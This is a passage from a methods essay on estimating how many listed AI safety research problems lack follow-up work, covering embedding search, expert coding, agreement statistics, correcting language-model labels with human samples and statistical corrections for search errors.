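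These judges had agreed with the known labels on 20 of 23 true matches, which is some reason to trust their verdicts. However, all three belong to the same family of models as the one that rewrote the papers, and no person checked the eight pairs. A precision of about 27% is low for a finished list but workable for candidates that someone will read.

### Applying the method to a safety problem

The benchmark covers shared computations across fields, so we can only infer that the method would help find renamed safety problems, and its performance may not transfer directly. Papers on maximizing empowerment and papers on penalizing it would have similar fingerprints despite their opposite aims. Penalizing side effects and having the robot ask a person first are different computations that address the same problem, so the method could easily separate papers on them. It also skips papers in which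 it finds no computation, which would exclude much of the early, argumentative writing on AI safety and most work on governance.

For a neglect measure, the rewriting should therefore describe the problem instead of the computation. The instructions could ask for the four parts used to compare problems: the system, the feared failure, the assumptions and what would count as an answer. Such a version hasn't been tested, but an example shows what it might change. A query for the side-effects problem in the field's own terms could read:

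*How can a reinforcement learning agent avoid negative side effects when its reward function ignores most of the environment?*

Without terms of art, it becomes:

*A machine chooses actions that raise its score on one task. The score leaves out most of the machine's surroundings. How can designers stop it from damaging other things when they can't list in advance everything it might damage?*

The following later works are invented, and the effects are what one would expect from the wording.

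| Later work | Likely effect of the restatement | Relation to the listed problem |
|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot that learns not to damage objects nobody listed | Moves up | Same question |
| A coding agent that deletes files the user never mentioned | Moves up | Same question in a new setting |
| "We compare three side-effect penalties for reinforcement learning" | Moves down | Same question |
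| Drug trials that report side effects | Moves down | Same word only |
| A factory that pollutes a river because its accounts ignore the damage | Moves up | Same topic at most |
| A warehouse robot with a map of the shelves it must not touch | Moves up | Special case |

Searching with the restatement adds papers that describe the failure in ordinary words but loses some that rely on the technical name. It also produces new false matches, because a score can leave out a river as well as a vase. The word "score" could also bring in papers on school examinations. Restricting the search to computer science would help, but it would exclude any paper that addressed the problem from economics.

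Only one clause of the 40-word query specifies that designers can't list the damage in advance, so a paper that gives the robot a map of the shelves could rank as high as one that solves the harder problem. A reader has to check whether each paper meets that condition.

Rewriting the later abstracts in the same way should help with the coding-agent paper and the paper on penalties, since all the texts would then use similar language. The analyst should use the same language model and instructions throughout. In Kulikowski's larger collection, labels from a more capable model produced worse matches than those from a cheaper one, because its finer distinctions separated papers that belonged together.

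Since each query finds papers the other misses, the analyst can run both and combine the two rankings. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) does this for embeddings and word matching with reciprocal rank fusion. In its simplest form, without weights, a paper's score is:

score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank in the first list) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank in the second list)

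A paper that ranks 5th in one list and 200th in the other scores 1/65 + 1/260, or about 0.019. A paper that ranks 60th in both scores lower, at about 0.017. A high rank for either query is therefore enough to keep a paper near the top.

### How much current search models miss

Newer general-purpose models do better than SPECTER on ordinary searches. For queries about machine learning and language processing, *MuninAI* found that one such model placed 83% of the relevant papers in its first 100 results, compared with 70% for word matching. Those subjects are close to AI safety, so an analyst could expect a similar gain for problems whose vocabulary has mostly stayed the same.

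The results are much worse when the useful paper is on another topic. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,300 problem statements from 26 fields. For each one, a search method had to find the single useful paper among 151 candidates. That paper was on a different topic, but the researchers who originally faced the problem had cited it and used an idea from it. The other 150 papers looked relevant but couldn't solve the problem.

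The best of eleven search methods placed the useful paper in its top ten for 26% of the statements, compared with 9% for SPECTER2 and 7% expected by chance. A language model that read and compared the candidates reached 81%. The text evidently contained the information needed to recognize the paper, but the embeddings had not captured it.

The choice of training examples explains much of this. Jung and colleagues trained a small embedding model on 10,573 pairs, each matching a problem with a useful paper from another topic, and its success rate rose from 12% to 50%. Training on the same number of SPECTER's citation pairs left the rate at 13% or lower. Larger models trained on the new pairs reached about 70%, and the gains extended to broad areas of science excluded from the training. Training a model on known cases of renaming in other fields might therefore improve searches in AI safety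 too, though this has not been tried.

These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of finding renamed problems. Jung and colleagues excluded pairs of papers that address the same problem, because they wanted ideas that carry over from one problem to another. Many of their correct answers would count here as the same method for another purpose. But searching only 151 candidates is easier than searching a whole field, where an analyst has to find the paper among many thousands.

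Rewriting only the query also helps. In one technique, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the query, and the program searches for papers similar to it. This raised the success rate of plain word matching from 16% to 44%. The technique adds words that a solution might contain, whereas Kulikowski's rewriting removes words that tie a paper to its field. An analyst can use both, since only the added words will match an abstract that has not been rewritten.

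A sensible procedure is to use an embedding search to narrow the field to a few hundred papers and then have a language model read them, much as mathematicians have used language models to look for overlooked solutions to the Erdős problems. However, the language model will miss any paper that the search left out.

### Old problems and recent papers

Most tests of embeddings across time cover much longer periods than the decade since the early lists of AI safety problems. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) compared historical and modern versions of 732 sentences and found an average similarity of 0.938 with the best model. Old wording alone therefore did little to lower the similarity between sentences with the same meaning. Matching follow-up work to a listed problem is harder, because a later paper seldom repeats the original sentence by sentence.

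Wu, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Matching Meaning at Scale*. They used embeddings to search a collection of 18th-century books for passages that take up ideas from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), and five experts judged the results. For two of Locke's passages, the experts read the 200 closest results after removing known quotations. They found 313 works that paraphrased or engaged with Locke's ideas and 22 that repeated his wording. The embeddings found many uses of Locke that a search for quotations would miss.

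That is a favorable result, since Wu and colleagues chose the two passages partly because their matches stood out clearly. Across all 20 passages in the study, 62% of the top five results were real matches and 24% only shared a topic. The search also still relied on shared words. Real matches near the top of the ranking had an average word overlap of 3% with Locke's text, compared with 0.9% for those near the bottom. Only ten real matches were near the bottom, but the pattern suggests that the search is still most likely to miss the most thoroughly reworded follow-up.

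For AI safety, a query in the language of 2016 may favor papers from about 2016 and make later interest appear to fade. *HistoRAG* addresses this bias by dividing the collection into periods and taking the same number of results from each. An analyst could take the 50 closest papers from every two-year period since the list appeared. Some will be less similar to the query than papers the analyst leaves out. In the *Der Spiegel* collection, the articles this method added had an average similarity of 0.703, compared with 0.753 for those it displaced. This loss of similarity is acceptable when the question is whether anyone still works on a problem.

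Relevant work can also move to new places quickly. *Still Fresh?* (2026) searched snapshots of technical documentation from 2024 and 2025. For questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building programs on language models, the project's code repository held 50.9% of the relevant documents in 2024. By 2025 its share had fallen, and the rest came from a wider range of projects. An analyst who searches only the conferences and websites that mattered when a list appeared could miss newer work, however good the embeddings are.

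### Where to stop reading

A search can use a fixed similarity score as its cut-off, but a lower score lets in looser matches. In *Tracing the Genealogies of Ideas with Large Language Model Embeddings*, Li (2024) searched 19th-century books for sentences similar to Charles Darwin's, using three thresholds. Above 0.95, the matches were mostly direct quotations, and above 0.90 they included paraphrases. At 0.85, they included a pairing of Darwin's "web of affinities" between species with George Eliot's image of human lives woven together, which Li calls a speculative match.

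Those numbers don't carry over to other models or even to other queries. Wu and colleagues found that the scores of real and false matches overlapped heavily and that the best threshold differed widely from one passage to the next. A 1956 *Der Spiegel* article about workers' fear of automation had a similarity of 0.739, while a 1953 article in the magazine that discussed technical progress only in general terms had 0.762. A language model rated the first 9 out of 10 for relevance and the second 6, so a cut-off of 0.75 would have kept only the less relevant article.

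A fixed threshold is no safer when applied to a language model's ratings. *HistoRAG* had four models rate the same 30 letters. The models ranked the letters almost identically, but one never gave a score below 5, even to letters it described as irrelevant. Keeping every letter above a certain score would have produced very different collections depending on the model.

It is better to read the results in order of rank and decide how far to go based on what they contain. Wu and colleagues first checked the top 20 results for a passage and every sixth result after that, down to rank 200. They read all 200 only where the sample kept turning up real matches. This saves effort in a study of an active subject, but it would be a mistake in a study of neglect, where the problems with few matches need the most thorough search.

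To calculate the neglect rate, the analyst can stop reading abstracts for a problem once it has enough true matches to count as active. If the threshold is three follow-up works, a busy problem may reach it within the first ten abstracts. The analyst can use the time saved on problems that still have fewer than three matches after several hundred abstracts.

For those problems, checking a random sample of the remaining papers will often miss the relevant ones. If the unread abstracts include three matches and the analyst reads a random tenth of them, the chance of missing all three is about 0.9³, or 73%. The analyst would then call an active problem neglected. Reading further down the ranking, or searching again with a differently worded description, is more likely to find the matches.

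## Expert coding of candidate matches

Keyword and embedding searches only find candidate matches, so someone has to decide which of them address the listed problem. In expert coding, informed readers decide this using written rules.

### From written rules to published verdicts

The analyst first writes a manual that describes each listed problem by the system involved, the feared failure, the assumptions made and what would count as an answer. The manual also specifies which relations on the five-step scale count as follow-up and gives borderline examples, such as the warehouse robot with a map of the shelves. Coders also need an "unclear" option, because an abstract often omits the assumption they need to classify the match.

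A pilot round tests the manual on a few papers. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, ran one for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. Their task resembled matching papers to a listed problem, because a study may track eye movements without addressing what a look means to other people, and a relevant study may never use the reviewers' terms. The lead researcher and four trained students independently judged 28 records, discussed their disagreements and revised the manual. The lead then screened 1,131 titles and abstracts, and the students divided the same set among themselves. Despite the pilot, the lead and the students agreed on only 72.8% of the records. They did not run a second pilot round, which would be a sensible precaution for a task this difficult.

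At least two coders should judge every candidate. After reading the full texts, Figalová and colleagues identified 316 relevant records. The lead's screening had kept 83% of them and the students' 82%, but together they had kept 98%, because each had caught about 50 that the other missed. The true figures are probably lower, because the full-text stage covered only records that the lead, the students or one of two language model screenings had kept, and all four may have missed others. For a neglect measure, a candidate should go on to a full reading if either coder accepts it or is unsure. This means more reading, since the two human screenings together kept 57% of all records, while neither alone kept more than 45%.

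Coders should work without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing which search produced a candidate. A coder who knows that a paper cites *Concrete Problems* may read the side-effects problem into it. The analyst can mix the results of all the searches and remove author names and references from the text for the first reading.

The mix should also include decoys, papers the analyst already knows are false matches. For the side-effects problem, a paper on maximizing empowerment would be a good decoy. If the coders accept 3 of 30 decoys, they are probably accepting about a tenth of similar false matches. The analyst can also add a few true matches with unfamiliar wording to estimate how many true matches the coders miss.

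Forensic scientists have proposed a similar use of decoys. In one experiment from *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), 347 students compared fingerprints from a crime scene either with a suspect's print alone or with a lineup of the suspect's print and three decoys. The decoys reduced false matches to innocent suspects from 35.7% to 13.2%, but also reduced correct matches to guilty suspects from 67.7% to 38.5%, with many students picking a decoy instead.

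Students using the lineup could choose only one print, so choosing a decoy ruled out choosing the suspect's. Coders who give a separate verdict on each paper should avoid most of this loss, though the experiment didn't test this. The students who saw decoys were also more overconfident, even though they were told of their mistake whenever they picked a decoy. Decoys are therefore more useful for measuring coders' errors than for training them.

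When coders disagree, they explain their reasons, and a third reader settles any disagreement that remains. The third reader should also check some of the agreements, because two coders can make the same mistake. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, recommend choosing cases for review at random, with known probabilities that are high for disagreements and lower for agreements. If the third reader checks a random tenth of the agreements, each error found represents about ten among all the agreements.

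The analyst publishes every verdict, along with the passage that supports it and each coder's original judgment. A reader who prefers a narrower or broader criterion can then recalculate the neglect rate without repeating the search. The rejected candidates are especially important to include because a finding of neglect depends on rejecting them.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders judge 100 candidates. Coder A marks 20 as matches, Coder B marks 16, and they give the same verdict on 88.

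| | B: match | B: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: match | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A: no match | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Agreement of 88% sounds high, but two coders who mark few matches will agree on most papers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*_c) ÷ (1 − *p*_c)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*_c is the agreement expected if each coder had assigned the same number of each verdict at random. By chance, both would mark a paper as a match with probability 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032, and both would reject it with probability 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672. Chance agreement is therefore 0.704, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) ÷ (1 − 0.704) = 0.176 ÷ 0.296, or about 0.59. This means the coders achieved about 59% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

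Raw agreement overstates coders' reliability when matches are rare, because agreement on the many obvious rejections outweighs disagreement on the few plausible matches. If two coders each marked five of the 100 papers as matches, with none in common, they would still agree on 90% of the papers. Kappa would be about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

Kappa has the opposite weakness, since it can be low even when coders seldom disagree. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because both had approved nearly all the eyes. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the agreed verdicts were 27 approvals and 26 rejections, kappa rose to 0.77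 with the same raw agreement. They also warn that the usual verbal labels for kappa are somewhat arbitrary. A kappa of 0.18 is "slight" agreement on one scale and "poor" on two others.

So an analyst shouldn't compare the kappas of two listed problems if matches are much rarer for one than for the other. Reporting positive agreement also helps. This is twice the number of shared matches divided by the total number of matches the two coders marked. In the example with 100 candidates, the coders shared 12 matches and marked 36 in total, so positive agreement is 24 ÷ 36, or 67%. The same calculation for rejections gives 93%. The 67% is more informative for a neglect measure. The coders agreed on only half of the 24 papers that at least one of them accepted.

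None of these measures shows whether the coders are right. Two coders who misunderstand a listed problem in the same way can have a kappa of 1.

### Telling experts to look for a source

Experts can miss a match because nobody asked them to look for one. In a 2024 study, experts rated research proposals written by a language model as more novel than proposals written by people. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts in language processing to presume that AI-written research had borrowed from existing papers, and to find those papers.

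The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on 12 topics in the experts' own specialties, and the other 14 came from earlier studies, which had presented them as examples of what AI could do. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the methods of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the supposed sources' authors to check those scores.

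The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. The share was 36% including the claims for which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors.

One of the copied documents was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a showcase proposal from the 2024 study. Its method matched, step by step, that of a 2023 paper on estimating a language model's uncertainty. The earlier paper used a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The proposal called this a "resonance graph", so a search for the original term would have missed the proposal. The experts in the 2024 study had not noticed the match, but Gupta and Pruthi's experts did, and the researchers who wrote the 2023 paper confirmed it.

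The instruction to look for a source probably explains much of the difference, because experts looking for a source have to compare the method with specific papers, while experts rating novelty can go by whether an idea feels familiar. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts rated AI-written plans without being told to look for sources, and gave those on AI and technology an average of 4 out of 5 for novelty. But none of these studies isolates the effect of the instruction. Gupta and Pruthi had no comparison group with neutral instructions. They also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so some of the borrowing they found may be just as common in human work.

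Gupta and Pruthi also gave instructions that could produce false matches. They said they expected to find plagiarism, asked the experts to concentrate on strong cases, and suggested the mindset "Let me find the original paper to prove this point". Experts also chose which three of five proposals to examine, so they could pick the ones that looked most familiar. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge both sources of bias. Of the 18 claims that source authors checked, six fell to a score of 2 or 3.

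An error rate of one in three would be serious for a neglect measure. If problems with fewer than three follow-up works count as neglected, a problem with exactly three apparent follow-up works is misclassified when any of them is a false match. If each has an independent one-in-three chance of being false, the chance of misclassification is 70%.

An analyst can use a suspicious searcher to find candidate matches without relying on that person to judge them. The searcher looks as hard as possible for work that could match a listed problem. Coders who took no part in the search then judge the results, mixed with decoys, under neutral instructions.

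### Whose judgment counts

The researchers who wrote a list know best what they meant by a problem, including assumptions they never stated. But they also have an interest in the result. Those who want their list to look influential may accept loose matches, while those who still work on a problem may feel that nobody else has understood it. Some would have to judge their own papers, as Amodei would with the later work on constrained reinforcement learning. After ten years, their memory of what a problem meant may also have changed to fit what the field did with it.

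The source authors in Gupta and Pruthi's study had a similar stake, since a confirmed claim credited them with an idea. They still rejected a third of the claims they checked, so having a stake doesn't always make people confirm claims too readily. However, they were comparing a document with a specific method of their own, which leaves less room for interpretation than comparing one with a paragraph describing an open problem.

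Researchers in the later field know its current vocabulary, including terms such as "resonance graph", and can tell whether a result matches its description in the abstract. But they may resist a match that makes their own work look less original, or accept one that makes it look relevant to AI safety. They may also read today's version of a problem into the old text. For example, someone who works on language models could easily take "reward hacking" in the 2016 list to mean cheating on coding tests.

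Outsiders have less at stake, but they know less and are more likely to rely on shared words, which is the mistake coding is supposed to correct. Training helps. The students in the gaze study found almost as many relevant records as the lead researcher, though they also kept more irrelevant ones. That comparison favors the lead researcher, because they alone made the final decisions on the full texts and so partly judged their own screening.

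Each group should probably do the work where its bias does the least harm. The list's authors can clarify what each problem meant before seeing any candidate papers. A researcher from the later field and a trained outsider can then code the papers independently. If the outsider accepts many papers that the specialist rejects, they may be disagreeing about words or about originality, and their written reasons should show which.

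### Language models as coders

A language model can read thousands of candidates, but it can only recognize a source that it has found. Gupta and Pruthi tested this with 480 proposals deliberately plagiarized from known papers using GPT-4o. The table shows the share of proposals that each model identified as plagiarized.

| What the model had to work with | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
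| The proposal and its source | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| The proposal alone | 32.7% | 1.3% |

On a smaller set of 36 proposals, the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin and the research search system OpenScholar identified none. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the plagiarized versions. Every proposal in the test was plagiarized, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't measure how often these tools wrongly flag original proposals.

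Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured both kinds of error with newer models. They reworded 95 papers into 380 disguised proposals and used automated checks to test whether each was new compared with a set of up to 20 papers, first with the proposal's source paper in the set and then without it. One check, taken from the system behind the 2024 study, rejected all 380 proposals when the source was present. It also rejected 359 when the source was absent, so its perfect score is little evidence that it could recognize the source.

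Liu and colleagues' own check, ClaimNov, breaks a proposal into separate claims and compares each with claims from earlier papers. A language model then judges the whole proposal based on all the comparisons.

| Method | Rejected with source present | Rejected with source removed |
|---|---|---|
| Check from the 2024 study | 380 | 359 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 |
| ClaimNov without the claim comparisons | 373 | 57 |
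| ClaimNov, rejecting if any central claim matches | 380 | 197 |

Comparing claims one at a time clearly reduced false alarms, which supports asking coders separately about the system, failure, assumptions and answer. But treating any single match as decisive made the results much worse, so the verdict has to be based on all the parts together.

The disguised proposals were copies, but most follow-up work only partly overlaps with a listed problem, and ClaimNov did much worse on partial overlap. Liu and colleagues collected 160 cases in which a conference reviewer had named an earlier paper as the source of one contribution. ClaimNov ranked that paper first in only 21% of them. The main test may also overstate the system's performance because the model that wrote the disguises also gave the verdicts. A similar concern applies to Kulikowski's three judges. Using another company's model as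 the judge would reduce the chance of shared errors.

A model's verdicts can also vary between identical runs. Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same records and instructions twice. Each run found about 83% of the relevant records, about as many as either human screening, but their verdicts differed on 94 of the 1,131 records, 29 of which were relevant. Batch size had a larger effect. GPT-5.4 found only 67% of the relevant records when it received all 1,131 in one file instead of in batches of about 100. An analyst should therefore use small batches, run the model at least twice, and keep any paper that any run accepts.

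Pairing a person with a model worked nearly as well as pairing two people. The lead researcher and GPT-5.4 together found 307 of the 316 relevant records, while the lead and the students found 310 with almost the same amount of full-text reading. However, seven relevant records each turned up in only one of the nine human and model screenings, always a human one.

#### Correcting a model's labels with a human sample

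Even an accurate model overcounts when true matches are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are true matches, and a model accepts 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It will accept 45 true matches and about 48 false ones, for a total almost double the real number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that correctly accepts 90% of true cases and correctly rejects 70% of false ones will overestimate the share of true cases whenever that share is below 75%.

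To correct the total, human coders label a random sample of the same candidates. If the model accepts 19 papers in a sample of 200 and the humans accept 10, the model's share is 4.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from its overall share of 9.3% gives 4.8%, close to the true 5%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes this method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues instead use the sample to estimate the model's error rates for true and false matches, then calculate the real share from those rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the second method becomes unstable if the model is only slightly better than chance.

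The sample has to be large. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 human labels to narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points, which is far too wide if only 5% of candidates are true matches. A random sample of 200 would then contain about ten true matches, so chance could change the estimate considerably. Sampling more heavily from the papers that the model accepted makes better use of the coders' time, as long as the analyst records each paper's probability of selection and weights the results accordingly.

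Human labels contain errors too. Chew and Williams address this in two stages. They use the cases an expert reviewed to correct the coders' labels, then use the corrected labels to adjust the model's. In their tests, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed cases, provided the coders' labels contained useful information.

Correcting for labeling errors does not guarantee a right conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science labeling tasks with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Using 100 human labels alone often protected better against false discoveries than adding 100,000 model labels to them. Statistical corrections also reduced false discoveries, but the tests then missed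 more real effects, with the share missed rising by up to 60 percentage points.

Conclusions were most likely to be wrong near the threshold for statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%. A neglect measure also has a threshold, the minimum number of follow-up works, and a model's mistakes matter most near it. A corrected total estimates how many matches there are but doesn't show which papers or problems the model got wrong. For any problem near the minimum, people should therefore read every paper the model accepted and the highest-ranked of those it rejected.

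When a person and a model disagree about a match, the model may be right. Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, examined cases where a reasoning model had classified a passage as relevant but human annotators had labeled it irrelevant. Most of these apparent errors turned out to be mistakes in the human labels. Whoever settles such disagreements should therefore see both sets of reasons without knowing which came from the model.

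## How the neglect rate changes after correction

In an invented example, an analyst traces citations for 40 problems and finds no follow-up work for 16 of them, so the neglect rate is 40%. The analyst then searches for uncited work on those 16, and coders accept follow-up work for 9. The corrected neglect rate is 7 out of 40, or 17.5%.

The corrected neglect rate is still uncertain because searching and coding can miss real follow-up work or accept false matches. If the analyst knows roughly how often each error occurs, a short calculation can correct for both.

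### Correcting the count for both errors

Suppose the analyst searches for work on *N* problems, of which *T* truly have follow-up. The sensitivity, *s*, is the chance of reporting follow-up for a problem that has it. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the chance of reporting follow-up for a problem that has none. The expected number of problems with reported follow-up, *R*, is:

*R* = *sT* + *f*(*N* − *T*)

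Solving for *T* gives:

*T* = (*R* − *fN*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, the example gives:

*T* = (9 − 0.1 × 16) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) = 7.4 ÷ 0.7 = 10.6

So about 10.6 of the 16 problems have follow-up and 5.4 don't, which makes the neglect rate about 13.6%.

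Of the 7 that still look neglected, about 2 probably have follow-up work that the search missed, though the estimate doesn't show which. If a funder supported all 7, about 5 of them would be neglected.

The result also depends heavily on the error rates.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Problems with follow-up, out of 16 | Neglect rate for all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 16.9% |
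| 0.8 | 0 | 11.3 | 11.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 19.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 18.5 | Impossible |

With a false-positive rate of 0.3, the corrected rate is higher than the uncorrected 17.5%. In the last row, the estimated number of problems with follow-up exceeds the number the analyst searched for, so either the assumed error rates are wrong or chance has distorted the count. With so few problems, chance would typically move the estimate by about two problems, or five percentage points, even if the analyst knew both error rates exactly.

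### Where the error rates come from

To estimate sensitivity, the analyst can use documented cases of renaming, such as "low impact agents" and "side effects". The analyst gives the searchers only the old statement of each problem and counts how often they and the coders find the later work. If they succeed for 24 of 30 known pairs, the estimated sensitivity is 0.8.

With only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for 24 out of 30 is wide, from about 0.63 to 0.90. In the example, this corresponds to neglect rates from about 5% to 17%. Known pairs are also probably easier to detect than unknown ones, because somebody has already noticed them. The true sensitivity is therefore probably lower than 0.80, and the true neglect rate is probably lower than 13.6%.

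The pairs should also have about as much follow-up work as the listed problems. If a search has a 50% chance of finding each relevant paper, it has a 50% chance of finding any follow-up for a problem with one paper, but an 87.5% chance for a problem with three. Almost any search would do well on famous cases of renaming, which have hundreds of papers each. The analyst also cannot take the sensitivity from the ratio of hidden to explicit citations in physics, because that ratio describes well-known ideas that kept a recognizable name.

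The false-positive rate is easy to underestimate because coders judge papers, while the formula uses an error rate for problems. Suppose the coders read 50 irrelevant papers for a neglected problem and wrongly accept each with a probability of 5%. The chance that they accept at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If a problem counts as active only when it has at least three follow-up works, the chance of a false positive is still 46%. If one work is enough, the coders can wrongly accept only about 1 irrelevant paper in 500 to keep that chance near 10%. This is a strong reason to have a third reader check every accepted paper when a problem has only a few accepted papers.

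The analyst can measure the false-positive rate directly by taking problems with well-documented follow-up, removing all of that follow-up from the collection, and checking whether the coders still report a match. Someone then has to read any matches they report, because these may be real follow-up that nobody had documented. Agreement between coders can't replace this test.

### Problems that only appeared to have follow-up

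So far, the correction covers only the 16 problems for which citation tracing found nothing, and it assumes that the other 24 have follow-up work. If the analyst reads the citing papers for those 24 and finds that 5 of the problems are cited only in passing, the number of neglected problems rises from 5.4 to 10.4, and the neglect rate rises to about 26%.

That figure is probably too high, because nobody has yet searched for uncited work on those five problems. About two thirds of the original 16 had such work. If the same proportion of the five do, about 1.7 of them are neglected.

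| Stage | Problems without follow-up | Neglect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Citation tracing alone | 16 | 40% |
| After searching and coding | 7 | 17.5% |
| After correcting for errors in searching and coding | 5.4 | 13.6% |
| After adding five problems with only passing citations | 10.4 | 26.1% |
| After allowing for uncited work on those five | 7.1 | 17.8% |

Looking for missed work can only lower the neglect rate, and looking for passing citations can only raise it. An analyst with a view about whether a field neglects its problems could therefore reach their preferred answer by doing only one of these searches carefully.

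### Estimating how much work both searches missed

If a problem needs several follow-up works to count as active, the analyst also needs to know how many works have not been found. Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to answer a similar question about fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make another catch. If half of the later catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

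Two literature searches can take the place of the two catches. Suppose a keyword search finds 12 follow-up works on a problem, an embedding search finds 10, and 6 works appear in both. The keyword search found 6 of the embedding search's 10 works, so its estimated recall is 60%, which implies 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 works in total. This simple estimate tends to be too high for small samples, so statisticians often use a version known as Chapman's estimator, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found and *m* is the number shared:

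total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1 = (13 × 11) ÷ 7 − 1 = 19.4

The searches found 16 different works between them, so about 3 are missing.

The calculation is valid only if works found by one search are no more likely than other works to appear in the second search. Renamed works violate this condition. Suppose 20 works use familiar vocabulary and another 15 use a new name that neither search can match. The keyword search finds 12 of the familiar works, the embedding search finds 10, and 6 appear in both. These counts are the same as before because they include none of the renamed works, so the estimate is still 19.4, although there are 35 works.

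The estimate can also be too high if the searches cover different vocabularies. If one search finds 12 works, another finds 10, and only 1 work appears in both, Chapman's estimator gives a total of about 70. Even so, it helps to pair a word-based search with a citation-based one. With a third search, the analyst can make a separate estimate from each pair. Large differences between the estimates would suggest that the searches are not independent.

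The method doesn't help with problems that look neglected. When both searches find nothing, Chapman's estimator gives (1 × 1) ÷ 1 − 1 = 0, whether the problem is truly neglected or has 15 papers under another name. The method is most useful for active problems, where it shows roughly what share of the work the searches found. In the example, that share is 16 ÷ 19.4, or 82%. For problems that researchers have renamed, the share is probably at most 82%.

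### The uncited papers of Nobel laureates

A dispute about eminent scientists shows how much a rate based on missing citations can fall when someone checks the records. In *Thoughts on uncitedness*, Egghe, Guns and Rousseau (2011) were surprised that a Fields Medal-winning mathematician had many uncited publications. They then examined 18 Fields medalists and 57 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine.

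They looked up these researchers in the Web of Science database in late 2010 and counted a publication as never cited if it had appeared before 2006 and still had no citations. To test this cutoff, they checked 332 publications from 1990 in five leading biology journals. Of the 70 that had no citations after five years, only 4 were cited later. In each of the four fields, around 10% to 20% of the typical laureate's or medalist's publications were never cited.

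*Supposedly uncited articles of Nobel laureates and Fields medalists* (Heneberg, 2013) attributed most of these cases to errors. According to *Scrutinizing uncitedness of selective Indian physics and astronomy journals* (Das and Dutta, 2021), Heneberg found that over 90% of the uncited records were either not research articles, such as editorials, letters and meeting abstracts, or the result of mistakes in the database or the citing papers. When Heneberg counted only articles and reviews, the uncited share was below 1%, according to *Zero Impact* (Nicolaisen and Frandsen, 2019). Discover, reporting on an article by Richard Van Noorden, puts the figure for Nobel laureates' papers at 0.3%.

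Vocabulary drift didn't cause this fall, so the case can't show how much renamed work a citation count misses, but it shows that a rate can be wrong because of what the analyst counts. Lists of AI safety problems also contain items that aren't research problems, such as general remarks about why a subject matters. If 4 of the 16 apparently neglected items in the invented list were such remarks, removing them would reduce the neglect rate from 40% (16 of 40) to 33% (12 of 36) before anyone searched for uncited work.

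It is useful to report each step of a correction separately, as Harzing (2025) does in *Myth busted* for management articles published in 2020.

| Articles counted | Database | Uncited articles | Uncited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, just over 4,000 | Web of Science | 134 | 3.3% |
| Those with at least five pages | Web of Science | 115 | 2.88% |
| Of these, those in journals from English-speaking countries | Web of Science | 41 | 1.14% |
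| The same articles | Google Scholar | 6 | 0.17% |

The final rate is about one twentieth of the original, but only the last step found citations that the original count had missed. Dropping journals from other countries removed 74 uncited articles that were as genuine as the rest. These may be the most interesting articles for someone studying neglect, since work in a little-read journal is easy to overlook.

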